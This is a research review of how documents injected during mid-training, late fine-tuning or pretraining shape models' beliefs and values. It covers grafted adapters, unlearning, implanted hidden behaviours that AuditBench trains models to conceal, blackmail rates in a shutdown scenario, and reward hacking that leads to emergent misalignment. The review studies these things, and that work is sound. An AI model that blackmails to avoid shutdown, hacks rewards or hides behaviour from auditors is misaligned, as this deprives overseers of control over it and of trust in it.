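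Researchers can also reduce reality drift by putting a tag at the start of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did. On Qwen3-14B, tags lowered belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28% after late SDF and from 23% to 10% after grafting. They also lowered the behaviour score by about 13 and 10 points respectively, probably because ordinary prompts lack the tag. When Nutter and colleagues multiplied the adapters by 1.5 to strengthen the behaviour, late SDF again trailed the graft by 30 to 52 points in separation.

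Further training on conversations can also remove much of the drift. AuditBench includes a second stage that teaches a model to hide its behaviour. When this stage used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, belief in made-up entities fell to 12% in the late SDF models and 9% in the grafted ones, and belief in PRISM-4 and its maker fell to 34% in both. A preference-based version left a much larger gap between the two methods. The low drift of the mid-trained Qwen model may therefore be partly due to its later instruction tuning, and not only to the absence of a chat assistant when it learned from the documents.

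### Where in post-training the damage begins

Nutter and colleagues could also test which part of post-training makes a model vulnerable, because the OLMo team publishes checkpoints from every stage. OLMo-3-32B has two branches, Instruct and Think, that start from one mid-trained checkpoint. Nutter and colleagues trained a separate animal-welfare adapter on that checkpoint and on each branch's checkpoints after SFT, after training on preferred and rejected answers, and at the end of the branch. They then added each adapter to every checkpoint on its branch.

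Only the adapter trained before instruction tuning preserved preference coherence, and it did so at every later checkpoint. On the final Instruct model, coherence was 61.3 without an adapter, 63.4 with that adapter, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the others. Separation was 72.1 without an adapter, 69.5 with the early adapter, and between 41.8 and 48.7 with the others. The adapter trained at the SFT checkpoint caused damage even on the final model, so the later stages of post-training are not needed to cause it.

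However, the early adapter hardly installed the belief on the final Instruct model. By the probability measure, belief in the target entities rose from 24% to 48%, compared with 93% after late SDF. In written replies, the grafted model never affirmed that the entities existed, while the late SDF model did so 90% of the time. On the final Think model, belief by the probability measure was 74% with the graft and 89% after late SDF, but only 10% of the grafted model's written replies affirmed the belief. Teaching the model so little may be most of the reason the adapter left OLMo's other beliefs intact, but the false-fact experiment shows that it cannot be the whole reason in Qwen.

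Grafting may work poorly when an adapter is trained on a checkpoint much earlier than the model it is added to. *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters from a study in the same research programme, includes a series trained on successive OLMo-3-7B checkpoints. An adapter from the end of pretraining, before any mid-training, installed "essentially nothing" when added to the chat model. One from the SFT checkpoint did as well as training on the chat model directly. Each adapter comes from a single seed. A graft cannot show whether documents in pretraining would have an effect, because mid-training and post-training would then build on weights that those documents had already changed.

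Grafting was also less reliable with conversations than with documents. A model fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice can give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nutter and colleagues reproduced it by training Qwen's post-trained model directly, which then gave harmful answers 15% of the time with the medical data and 17% with the financial data. When they trained the base model on the same conversations and grafted the update at normal strength, the rates were 0.13% and zero. The rates reached 12% to 16% only at 2.5 to 3 times normal strength. They take this as evidence that the base model already has what it needs to generalise in this way, though testing only at normal strength would have led to the opposite conclusion.

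### Whether injected facts are easier to remove

Machine unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers often test unlearning methods on invented facts that they have just fine-tuned into a model, because they then know exactly what the model has to forget. *PULSE* (2025) noted that three common benchmarks test only knowledge added this way. If that knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, the benchmarks overstate how well unlearning works.

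The evidence suggests that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared celebrities that Llama2-7B knew from pretraining with invented people added by fine-tuning. Using five unlearning algorithms and the same number of questions about each person, it found that knowledge of the invented people was more vulnerable to unlearning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in two models that process both images and text. They compared real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones. Under identical settings, the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass through the unlearning data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

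Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Suppose a model's score on the target concept has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can change that score by at most K. The weights then have to move by at least d = γ/K. For pretrained knowledge, under the paper's assumptions, scores on other concepts fall by at least

(c/2)·d² − ε·d

where c describes how sharply those scores decline as the weights move, and ε allows for a small slope at the start. The cost is positive once d is larger than 2ε/c. For fine-tuned knowledge, a solution with no cost always exists, which is to return to the weights from before fine-tuning.

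This argument depends on a checkpoint that lacks the fact but contains everything else worth keeping. Such a checkpoint exists after late SDF. After mid-training, the last checkpoint without the documents also lacks the rest of mid-training and all of post-training, so returning to it would be very expensive. If the argument is right, facts from mid-training should behave more like pretrained ones, but none of these studies measured this.

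*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested whether retraining a model on some of the removed facts brings back others. For invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods but still high with the third. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, and notes that it tested only one fine-tuned dataset. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), basic unlearning methods seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, and methods that edit specific associations on pretrained knowledge. A ranking of methods based on injected facts could therefore be wrong for pretrained knowledge, which is what developers most often want to remove.

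The training stage may not be the main cause of these differences, because the comparisons, like Balesni and colleagues' two-hop tests, compared real facts learned in pretraining with invented facts learned in fine-tuning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) held the stage constant by using only fine-tuned facts. Facts were harder to remove when they had shared a passage with material the model was supposed to keep, even though the model had learned both groups of facts about equally well. A claim might therefore be hard to unlearn even after late SDF if the injected documents connect it to many familiar subjects.

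### Whether injected material is easier to detect

Researchers use models with implanted behaviours to test whether their tools could find a hidden problem in a real system. If mid-training leaves weaker traces in a model's activations than late SDF does, tools that succeed on late SDF models could fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour earlier.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) compared implanting a behaviour in a separate step after post-training with mixing the same data into the original post-training. It tested four kinds of interpretability tool, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Models trained on the mixed data were "fairly often" harder to interpret. The results also varied strongly and unpredictably with other training choices, even among models that showed the behaviour equally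 clearly.

This supports the suspicion that a separate final step makes detection unrealistically easy. But because the variation is unpredictable, a single pair of models cannot establish how much easier. Both versions also received the data during or after post-training, so the experiment does not measure how detectable a behaviour remains when a model learns it in mid-training and then goes through all of post-training.

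## What later training does to beliefs and values installed in mid-training

When researchers train a finished model on new documents, they usually test it straight away. Beliefs and values installed in mid-training have to survive all of post-training first. How much of them survives seems to depend on whether the later training supports them, conflicts with them or is unrelated to them.

Most of the evidence comes from alignment mid-training, which means training a base model on documents about the values, rules or character its developers want it to have. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, without user and assistant turns. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of post-training that the method is meant to address. Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will face, and the demonstrations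 they provide often fit more than one motive. A model that had already learned the intended motive might generalise correctly despite both weaknesses.

### When later training supports the same values

According to Baines and colleagues, the models in Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* were trained on documents about intended values, then fine-tuned on examples that did not make the motive clear. The documents influenced how the models generalised from those examples, including to behaviour the examples did not show. The values survived fine-tuning, but the examples did not conflict with them.

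Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also followed the effect through RL in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude base models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on generated documents about Anthropic's "constitution", which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. They then used a small set of ordinary chat transcripts to teach the models to hold a conversation. In one fictional test scenario, an AI agent is about to be shut down and could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted scenarios like this one.

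For the RL experiment, they prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and another was trained on the constitution documents before the same fine-tuning. The other two were also trained on the documents, but then one was fine-tuned on harmlessness and the other on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments that target harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that were more aligned at the start remained more aligned throughout RL.

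Only the two versions with identical fine-tuning isolate the effect of the documents. The RL rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, and the version without documents improved too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that values survive RL that supports them, but it doesn't show what RL on mathematics or software would do to them. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily prevent a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) if the RL environments encouraged it.

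Results from Anthropic's released models are harder to interpret. The company reports that its models have scored perfectly on the blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5, but it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and it changed several parts of training for later models.

Methods other than mid-training may also produce this kind of improvement. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Misbehaviour, averaged over three test scenarios, fell from 22% to about 1%. The 65% and 19% figures came from a different starting model and were averaged differently, so comparing the two results doesn't show which method works better.

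### A constitution in a 120-billion-parameter model

Cho and colleagues tested constitutional mid-training on Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on equal amounts of constitutional documents and general text, and a control copy on general text alone. Mid-training used about 1 billion tokens, and SFT and RL followed. Before SFT, the control copy chose blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 0% for the copy trained on constitutional documents.

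Nutter and colleagues then tested 400 responses from each of the released post-SFT and post-RL checkpoints. They also grafted the constitutional update onto the control's later checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Control | Constitutional mid-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | Not applicable |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After RL | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

SFT removed most of the benefit of constitutional mid-training. The remaining gap of 5.5 percentage points between the control and the mid-trained model could be due to chance, with 400 responses per model. The gap of 12.5 points after RL is too large to be due to chance, so mid-training still had some effect. The gap widened because the control became more likely to choose blackmail during RL, while the mid-trained model barely changed.

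SFT raised the model's rate from 0% to 31.5%, but it also raised the control's rate by 18 points, perhaps because fine-tuning made both models better at carrying out the scenario. The rise therefore does not measure how much of its constitution the model forgot. The figures from before SFT come from a different team's evaluation, so comparisons between that row and the others are less reliable than comparisons within a row. Baines and colleagues summarise Cho and colleagues' wider results as positive in several settings but weaker after SFT when models had to resist pressure or conflict.

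The graft almost eliminated blackmail because SFT and RL had no chance to weaken the added update. A researcher who used the graft to predict the effect of constitutional mid-training would have expected blackmail to fall by about 36 points after SFT and 45 after RL, but it fell by 5.5 and 12.5. The graft also overstated the benefit on three other groups of alignment tests after SFT, where it averaged 98, compared with 94 for the mid-trained model and 93 for the control.

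Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting to see the direction of an effect before a full run, but the size of the final effect depends on later training. Adding an update last could even underestimate the effect if later training strengthens what the documents taught.

### Post-training without alignment data

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment in which post-training included no safety training. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose aligned actions, another on the same amount of text in which AIs choose misaligned actions, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

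On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents scored best and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study that supplied the documents. This ranking did not hold on tests less similar to the training data. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The aligned documents led to less blackmail, but the misaligned documents led to better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

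Models trained on either set of documents also scored at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. If stories about misbehaving AIs help about as much as stories about well-behaved ones, the benefit probably doesn't come from the values in the stories. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. Kutasov and colleagues' RL experiment had no version trained on misaligned documents, so the same effect could explain part of the improvement they found.

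It is less clear how much of the documents' effect post-training erased. The documents may never have had much effect on the chat and agent tests, because those tests are so different from them. Alignment also improved on most of the chat tests during RL, even though the RL had no alignment data, so scores after post-training partly reflect general improvement in the model.

### Fine-tuning examples that conflict with mid-training

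Baines and colleagues designed a task that let them control how closely fine-tuning agreed with mid-training. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, then wrote two sets of documents about it. In the Charter documents, dispatchers follow a rulebook. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. Dispatchers assign the voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and use three further rules to break ties. In the Coin documents, dispatchers choose the crew with the lowest total cost.

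The researchers mid-trained base models of 12 to about 110 billion parameters on up to 1 billion tokens, half from the documents and half from general text. They then gave each model 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction tuning before fine-tuning it on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task.

In the ambiguous examples, the Charter and the lowest cost lead to the same choice. One example is a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs 3 sailors for 5 days. The cost of a crew is

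cost = mobilization fee + daily rate × sailors × days + supplements

Kest, the only crew with enough skill, costs 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins, and the next cheapest crew costs 510. Choosing Kest is therefore correct under both rules. If Kest cost 600 coins, the Charter would still require Kest, but a dispatcher who wanted the lowest cost would choose another crew.

After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples alone, the models' choices depended heavily on mid-training. On test voyages where the rules disagree, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the Charter 90% of the time after Charter mid-training and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after Coin mid-training. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice, the share of choices in which the Charter-trained model followed the Charter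 fell from 90% to 13%. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the Charter.

| Model | Mid-training tokens | Mid-training data | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | General text only | 22 | 8 |
| | | Charter | 65 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | General text only | 43 | 10 |
| | | Charter | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | General text only | 37 | 5 |
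| | | Charter | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | Charter | 89 | 17 |

Five times as much mid-training made little difference to GLM's final rate. Most conditions had only one training run, but the collapse appears in all three models. A smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters never responded to the Charter documents after ambiguous fine-tuning, so an experiment at that size would have missed the effect.

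The 164 examples make up only 2% of the data, but they are the only ones that distinguish the two rules. Choosing the lowest cost explains all 8,192 examples, while the Charter gets 164 of them wrong. Suppose that a model weighed the rules as a statistician would, with mid-training setting the initial odds in favour of the Charter:

odds after = odds before × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

Here λᵢ is the probability of example i under the Charter divided by its probability under the lowest-cost rule. An ambiguous example has a λ of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If each conflicting example had a λ of 0.97, which is very weak evidence, 164 of them would still reduce the odds by a factor of more than 100.

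This comparison explains why so few examples can matter, but not the whole loss. It predicts that mid-training should multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the fine-tuning data. With ambiguous examples, GLM's odds of following the Charter rather than the lowest cost were about 19 times as high after Charter mid-training as in the control. Applying that factor to the control's result with conflicting examples gives a rate of about 50%, but the observed rate was 13%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened what the model learned in mid-training as well as supplying evidence against it.

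Another mixture supports this. Most of the benefit of mid-training disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured the lowest cost and the rest were ambiguous, even though neither rule fitted all of the data.

Coin mid-training withstood later training somewhat better. After training on 164 examples that favoured the Charter, GLM chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and followed the Charter 38% of the time. The cheapest crew was still its most common choice, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions.

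The conflicting examples also made the Charter-trained model more sensitive to price. With ambiguous examples alone, the rate at which it followed the Charter changed little as the Charter's choice became more expensive. After the 164 conflicting examples, that rate fell sharply as the extra cost rose. A test in which following the rules costs little could therefore overestimate how much of the intended motive survives.

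### Rules that fine-tuning does not demonstrate

Alignment mid-training would be most useful if it could teach behaviour that later examples leave out. To test whether it can, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always favoured the Charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, appeared in the mid-training documents but never decided a fine-tuning example.

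The control learned the five demonstrated rules about as well as the Charter-trained model, so fine-tuning was enough to teach them. On test voyages that depended on the other two rules, Charter mid-training raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

Some of this gain came from demonstrations in the mid-training documents. About half of the Charter documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest only described how dispatchers think and behave. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with the same number of tokens of description, the gains shrank in both models. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B with ambiguous fine-tuning, the usual documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents without worked examples raised them only to 37%. These results make it less likely that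 describing good values will be enough in situations that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

In a second setting, fine-tuning reduced the use of rules that the training examples didn't demonstrate. The documents described Python 4, an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with a double semicolon. The fine-tuning examples used four of the rules. As fine-tuning went on, models of all three sizes applied those four more often and the other four less often. This surprised Baines and colleagues. The models may have learned that the other rules were optional, because they saw hundreds of correct programs that didn't use them.

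### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

Baines and colleagues also used RL instead of SFT on the ambiguous dispatching task. They needed a model that could reason reliably, so they grafted the mid-training update onto the official assistant version of Gemma 4 26B. Unlike the 120-billion-parameter grafts, these then had to persist through further training.

After SFT, the Charter graft followed the Charter more often than its control did, by 34 points in the paper's main text and 20 in its full results table. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. The control was mid-trained on 50 million tokens and the Charter graft on 190 million, so the content of the documents may not explain all of either difference.

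RL may have favoured the cheapest crew because it reinforces choices a model already makes. On the ambiguous task, following either rule earns the same reward. Before any training on the task, the Charter graft chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the Charter's choice 26% of the time, so RL had slightly more cheapest-crew choices to reinforce.

When the models could reason before answering, the Charter graft had a moderate advantage before RL and a slightly smaller one afterwards. It often reasoned with ideas from the Charter, sometimes in the exact words of the mid-training documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. The model could still recall what it had learned in mid-training, but this didn't determine its choices.

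### Stated beliefs and later behaviour

The two Charter-trained GLM models, one fine-tuned with conflicting examples and one without, could both recite the rules and claimed at similar rates to prefer following rules to making a profit. Yet one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, a difference that a developer would have missed by testing only their knowledge and stated preferences.

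Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence that stated values and behaviour are related. Across their experimental models, those that knew more about the constitution also chose blackmail less often. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and training on more could have improved both knowledge and behaviour without one causing the other. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This gap persisted after fine-tuning on high-quality answers and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

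*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned from later RL. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, as training on bad medical advice can. Earlier work found that telling the model in its training prompts that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to provide the same message in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. They mixed these documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

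They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Before RL, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view in debates and approved of its own hacking outputs more than the original model did.

After RL, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without them. Their average scores on ten measures of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models trained without the documents. Models that received the message in their prompts during RL scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The documents had already increased misalignment on one test before RL, but the result was similar when Jose and Stastny left that test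 out.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. A pretrained model probably already associates cheating with other bad behaviour, and more documents about reward hacking may have strengthened that link. As a positive control, they trained a model on documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and the model adopted those stances after it learned to hack. This fits the success of Li and colleagues, who, according to Jose and Stastny, linked traits that had no earlier connection.

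Jose and Stastny call their method midtraining, but they trained an adapter on a model that had already been through post-training. A base model might learn the association differently. The experiment still tests whether an implanted belief affects later learning, because the RL came after training on the documents. In this case, the belief tests did not predict the outcome.

### Differences between recipes

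Baines and colleagues caution that the leading AI companies probably use different, more effective methods. They deliberately kept their instruction tuning small, at about 10% of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training. The dispatching task has little moral content, and its fine-tuning examples gave the chosen crew without explaining the choice.

Training a model to behave well may work much better when the training text explains the reasons for good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided misbehaviour in scenarios like their tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the model's ethics and values. Those results come from SFT, but Anthropic's mid-training stories also gave the reasons for a character's decisions. Kutasov and colleagues say their results may depend on details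 of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of documents might work better.

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their published results can't establish why values persisted in one and faded in another. A more direct test would be to mid-train one model on documents like Anthropic's, then train copies of it with different kinds of RL, rewarding one for harmlessness, another for mathematics and code, and a third for tasks it could pass by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues report the persistence of constitutional mid-training only for RL aimed at harmlessness.

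## Injection tests inside full pretraining runs

The most direct way to test whether injection results hold for pretraining is to include the documents in pretraining and train the model to the end. Few researchers have done so, mainly because of the cost. At about six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, close to the largest OLMo 2 run, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the finished model on 100 million tokens of documents takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹, or 60,000 times less. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 449 trillion operations per second on each GPU and assumes a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. At those rates, the injection would cost about $21 and the pretraining run about $1.25 million.

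Adding the documents takes almost no extra compute, since they can replace ordinary text in a run that a developer has already planned. Measuring their effect takes far more, because it requires another run without the documents and one more for each change in timing, wording or amount. Resuming a checkpoint for a few thousand steps, as Chang and colleagues did, avoids most of that compute but leaves out nearly all of the training that would come before and after the documents. Researchers who wanted to study a whole run have therefore trained fairly small models or put many experiments into one run.

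### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model (1.5 billion parameters) from scratch on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of the text with data from ten experiments. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

The control was the original OLMo 2 run, which started from the same random weights and trained on the same batches except for the replacements. They took its checkpoint at 90,000 steps and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 10,000, as they had in their own run. The experiments hardly changed the model's overall performance. Validation loss was 2.610 with the experiments and 2.609 without them, and accuracy on benchmark questions not involved in any experiment was 55.2% with them and 55.5% without.

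In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to have learned it by the end. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented texts and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers and compared it with a target that rose steadily to 0.08. The program inserted more paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if the probability was below the target, and fewer if it was above. The probability ended at 0.05, and the model answered 25% of questions about the texts correctly.

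This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text. That is the same order of magnitude as the roughly 1 to 5 million tokens after which Slocum and colleagues' post-trained models began to adopt a false claim, even though the paraphrases here were mixed with thousands of times as much other text. The comparison is loose because the models differ nearly fiftyfold in size and an accuracy of 25% is only partial learning. The control program also kept changing the dose, so the experiment does not show what a constant dose with the same total would have achieved.

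In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted the answers to some benchmark questions only near the start of the run, then trained on about 150 billion tokens without them. Most of the effect disappeared. It was still detectable for questions that had appeared 144 times, but not for those with intermediate numbers of repetitions. Oddly, it was also detectable for the questions with the fewest repetitions, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start.

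Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work, and one of these directly tests whether a fine-tuning result holds in pretraining. Panda and colleagues had fine-tuned models on conversations that ended with a "canary", an added token or string that makes it easier to detect whether a model has trained on that conversation. Canaries made of rare tokens worked best, followed by tokens to which the model assigned low probability and then random tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk found the same order in pretraining. They aimed to reproduce the finding rather than the exact procedure, and they used different conversations, so their result is evidence that the ranking transfers but not that the effect sizes do.

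### Whether the experiments interfere

Putting several experiments into one run only works if they do not affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this formally. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) =ᵈ Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others, where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The outcome of an experiment then depends only on whether the run includes that experiment. Its effect is Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none), which needs one run with all the experiments and one without any.

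Checking the definition directly for ten experiments would take more than 1,000 pretraining runs, one for each combination of experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead tested pairs of experiments in short runs. They resumed an OLMo 2 checkpoint for 100 steps with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens, then measured the outcomes of all the others. They repeated this for each experiment and collected the results in a table, where any large number off the diagonal would be a sign that one experiment interfered with another.

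They first checked whether the method could detect interference by applying it to ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference between the experiments themselves with this method, including at a later checkpoint and in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method could miss interactions that involve three or more experiments or build up over a long run, although the results of testing all the experiments together also matched the separate results.

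The method did not suit one experiment, which removed 1,000 memorised passages from the whole training set to see whether the model could still complete them word for word. A checkpoint that has already trained on a passage cannot show the effect of its absence, even if the passage is left out for 100 steps. For the same reason, neither this method nor injection into a finished model can show what a model would be like if it had never trained on some material.

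### How well short runs predict the full run

Bordt and Pawelczyk designed the short runs to detect interference, not to predict effects in the full run, but their mathematics experiment allows a rough comparison. Synthetic arithmetic problems made up about 0.09% of the tokens in the full run and about 1% of a much smaller total in the short run.

| | Short resumed run | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 100,000 |
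| Tokens of arithmetic problems | About 2 million | 180 million |
| Gain on one-step problems | 45 points | 60 points |

The short run produced three quarters of the gain with a little over 1% of the data. Its result correctly indicated that the problems would help, but extrapolating from its gain per token would have greatly overestimated the gain from the full run. Accuracy on one-step problems also reached 99.6% in the full run, which left little room for a larger gain. The full run raised accuracy on five-step problems from 6% to 52%, but the short test did not cover these.

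Short runs on larger models gave smaller gains, 18 points at 7 billion parameters and 8 points at 13 billion, because those models could already solve most of the one-step problems. Results from injecting a skill into a small model are therefore weak evidence about larger models that learn the skill from ordinary text. Invented facts do not have this problem because no model can learn them from ordinary text.

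### Hubble and the timing of repeated texts

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the timing of documents more systematically. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text and inserted book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions. These texts totalled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. They assigned each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the number of repetitions.

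Six of the 1-billion-parameter models received the inserted texts during only part of training, two in the first or second half and four in a single quarter. When the texts were inserted in the first quarter, the final model had no measurable memory of them, although intermediate checkpoints show that it had learned them and then forgotten them. When all the texts were inserted in the last quarter, the final model remembered more of them than a model that had seen the same texts spread evenly through training.

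These are some of the cleanest results on timing, because the four quarter-length runs differ only in when the texts appear. The comparison with the evenly spread version is less clean, because packing the same copies into a quarter of the run also puts them four times closer together. Still, the results agree with the forgetting curves from resumed checkpoints and extend them from about 10 billion tokens to 100 billion. They suggest that a model retains a document's exact content only if the document keeps appearing or appears late in training.

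Spreading the same number of copies through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion also weakened memorization on nearly every test. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller one. To check whether different kinds of insertions interfered with each other, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one broad kind. The results matched those of the model trained with all the insertions.

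A model that remembers a text does not necessarily believe its claims, though. After seeing a biography 16 times, an 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the question repeated the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. With many repetitions, a version trained on paraphrased biographies did better on the name-only test than the version trained on exact copies, as one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's work.

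Wei and colleagues also inserted test questions in two formats. Models that had memorised a question in one format sometimes did worse on that question in the other format than on questions they had never seen. Wei and colleagues did not test whether documents that a model no longer remembers word for word still influence its values or how it interprets later text. The models were base models, so the experiment does not show how post-training changes these memories.

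### Documents about AI, early and late

Tice and colleagues tested how models behave instead of what they remember, and they also post-trained the models. They generated about 15 million documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. They then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

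Some models were trained on the documents throughout both stages, and others only during mid-training. For both groups, the documents made up about 1% of the tokens in the stages where they were used. A third group finished mid-training without the documents, then trained on another billion tokens, half from the documents and half from the mid-training data. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same training on preferred and rejected answers.

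Each test question offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table below shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated documents. The last column shows the results when the model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents | When the model saw them | Document tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with prompt |
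|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Not applicable | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
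| Misaligned AI | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Before post-training, documents introduced later had a stronger effect in both directions, even though the late versions used an eleventh of the tokens. After post-training, however, documents about aligned AI worked best when they had appeared throughout. The final-billion version was nearly as effective, and the mid-training version was clearly less effective. With the prompt, the first two versions were equally effective.

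These results offer little support for Brazilek and Tidmarsh's claim, based on this study, that late documents are less effective. The claim is wrong for the models before post-training. After post-training, the full-length version's advantage over the final-billion version was only 2 points, and it disappeared when the prompt was used. When Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text filtered to remove discussion of AI, the final-billion version did better without a prompt (11.9%, against 15.6% for the full-length version). The full-length models also saw eleven times as many document tokens, so even a consistent advantage could come from the amount rather than the timing.

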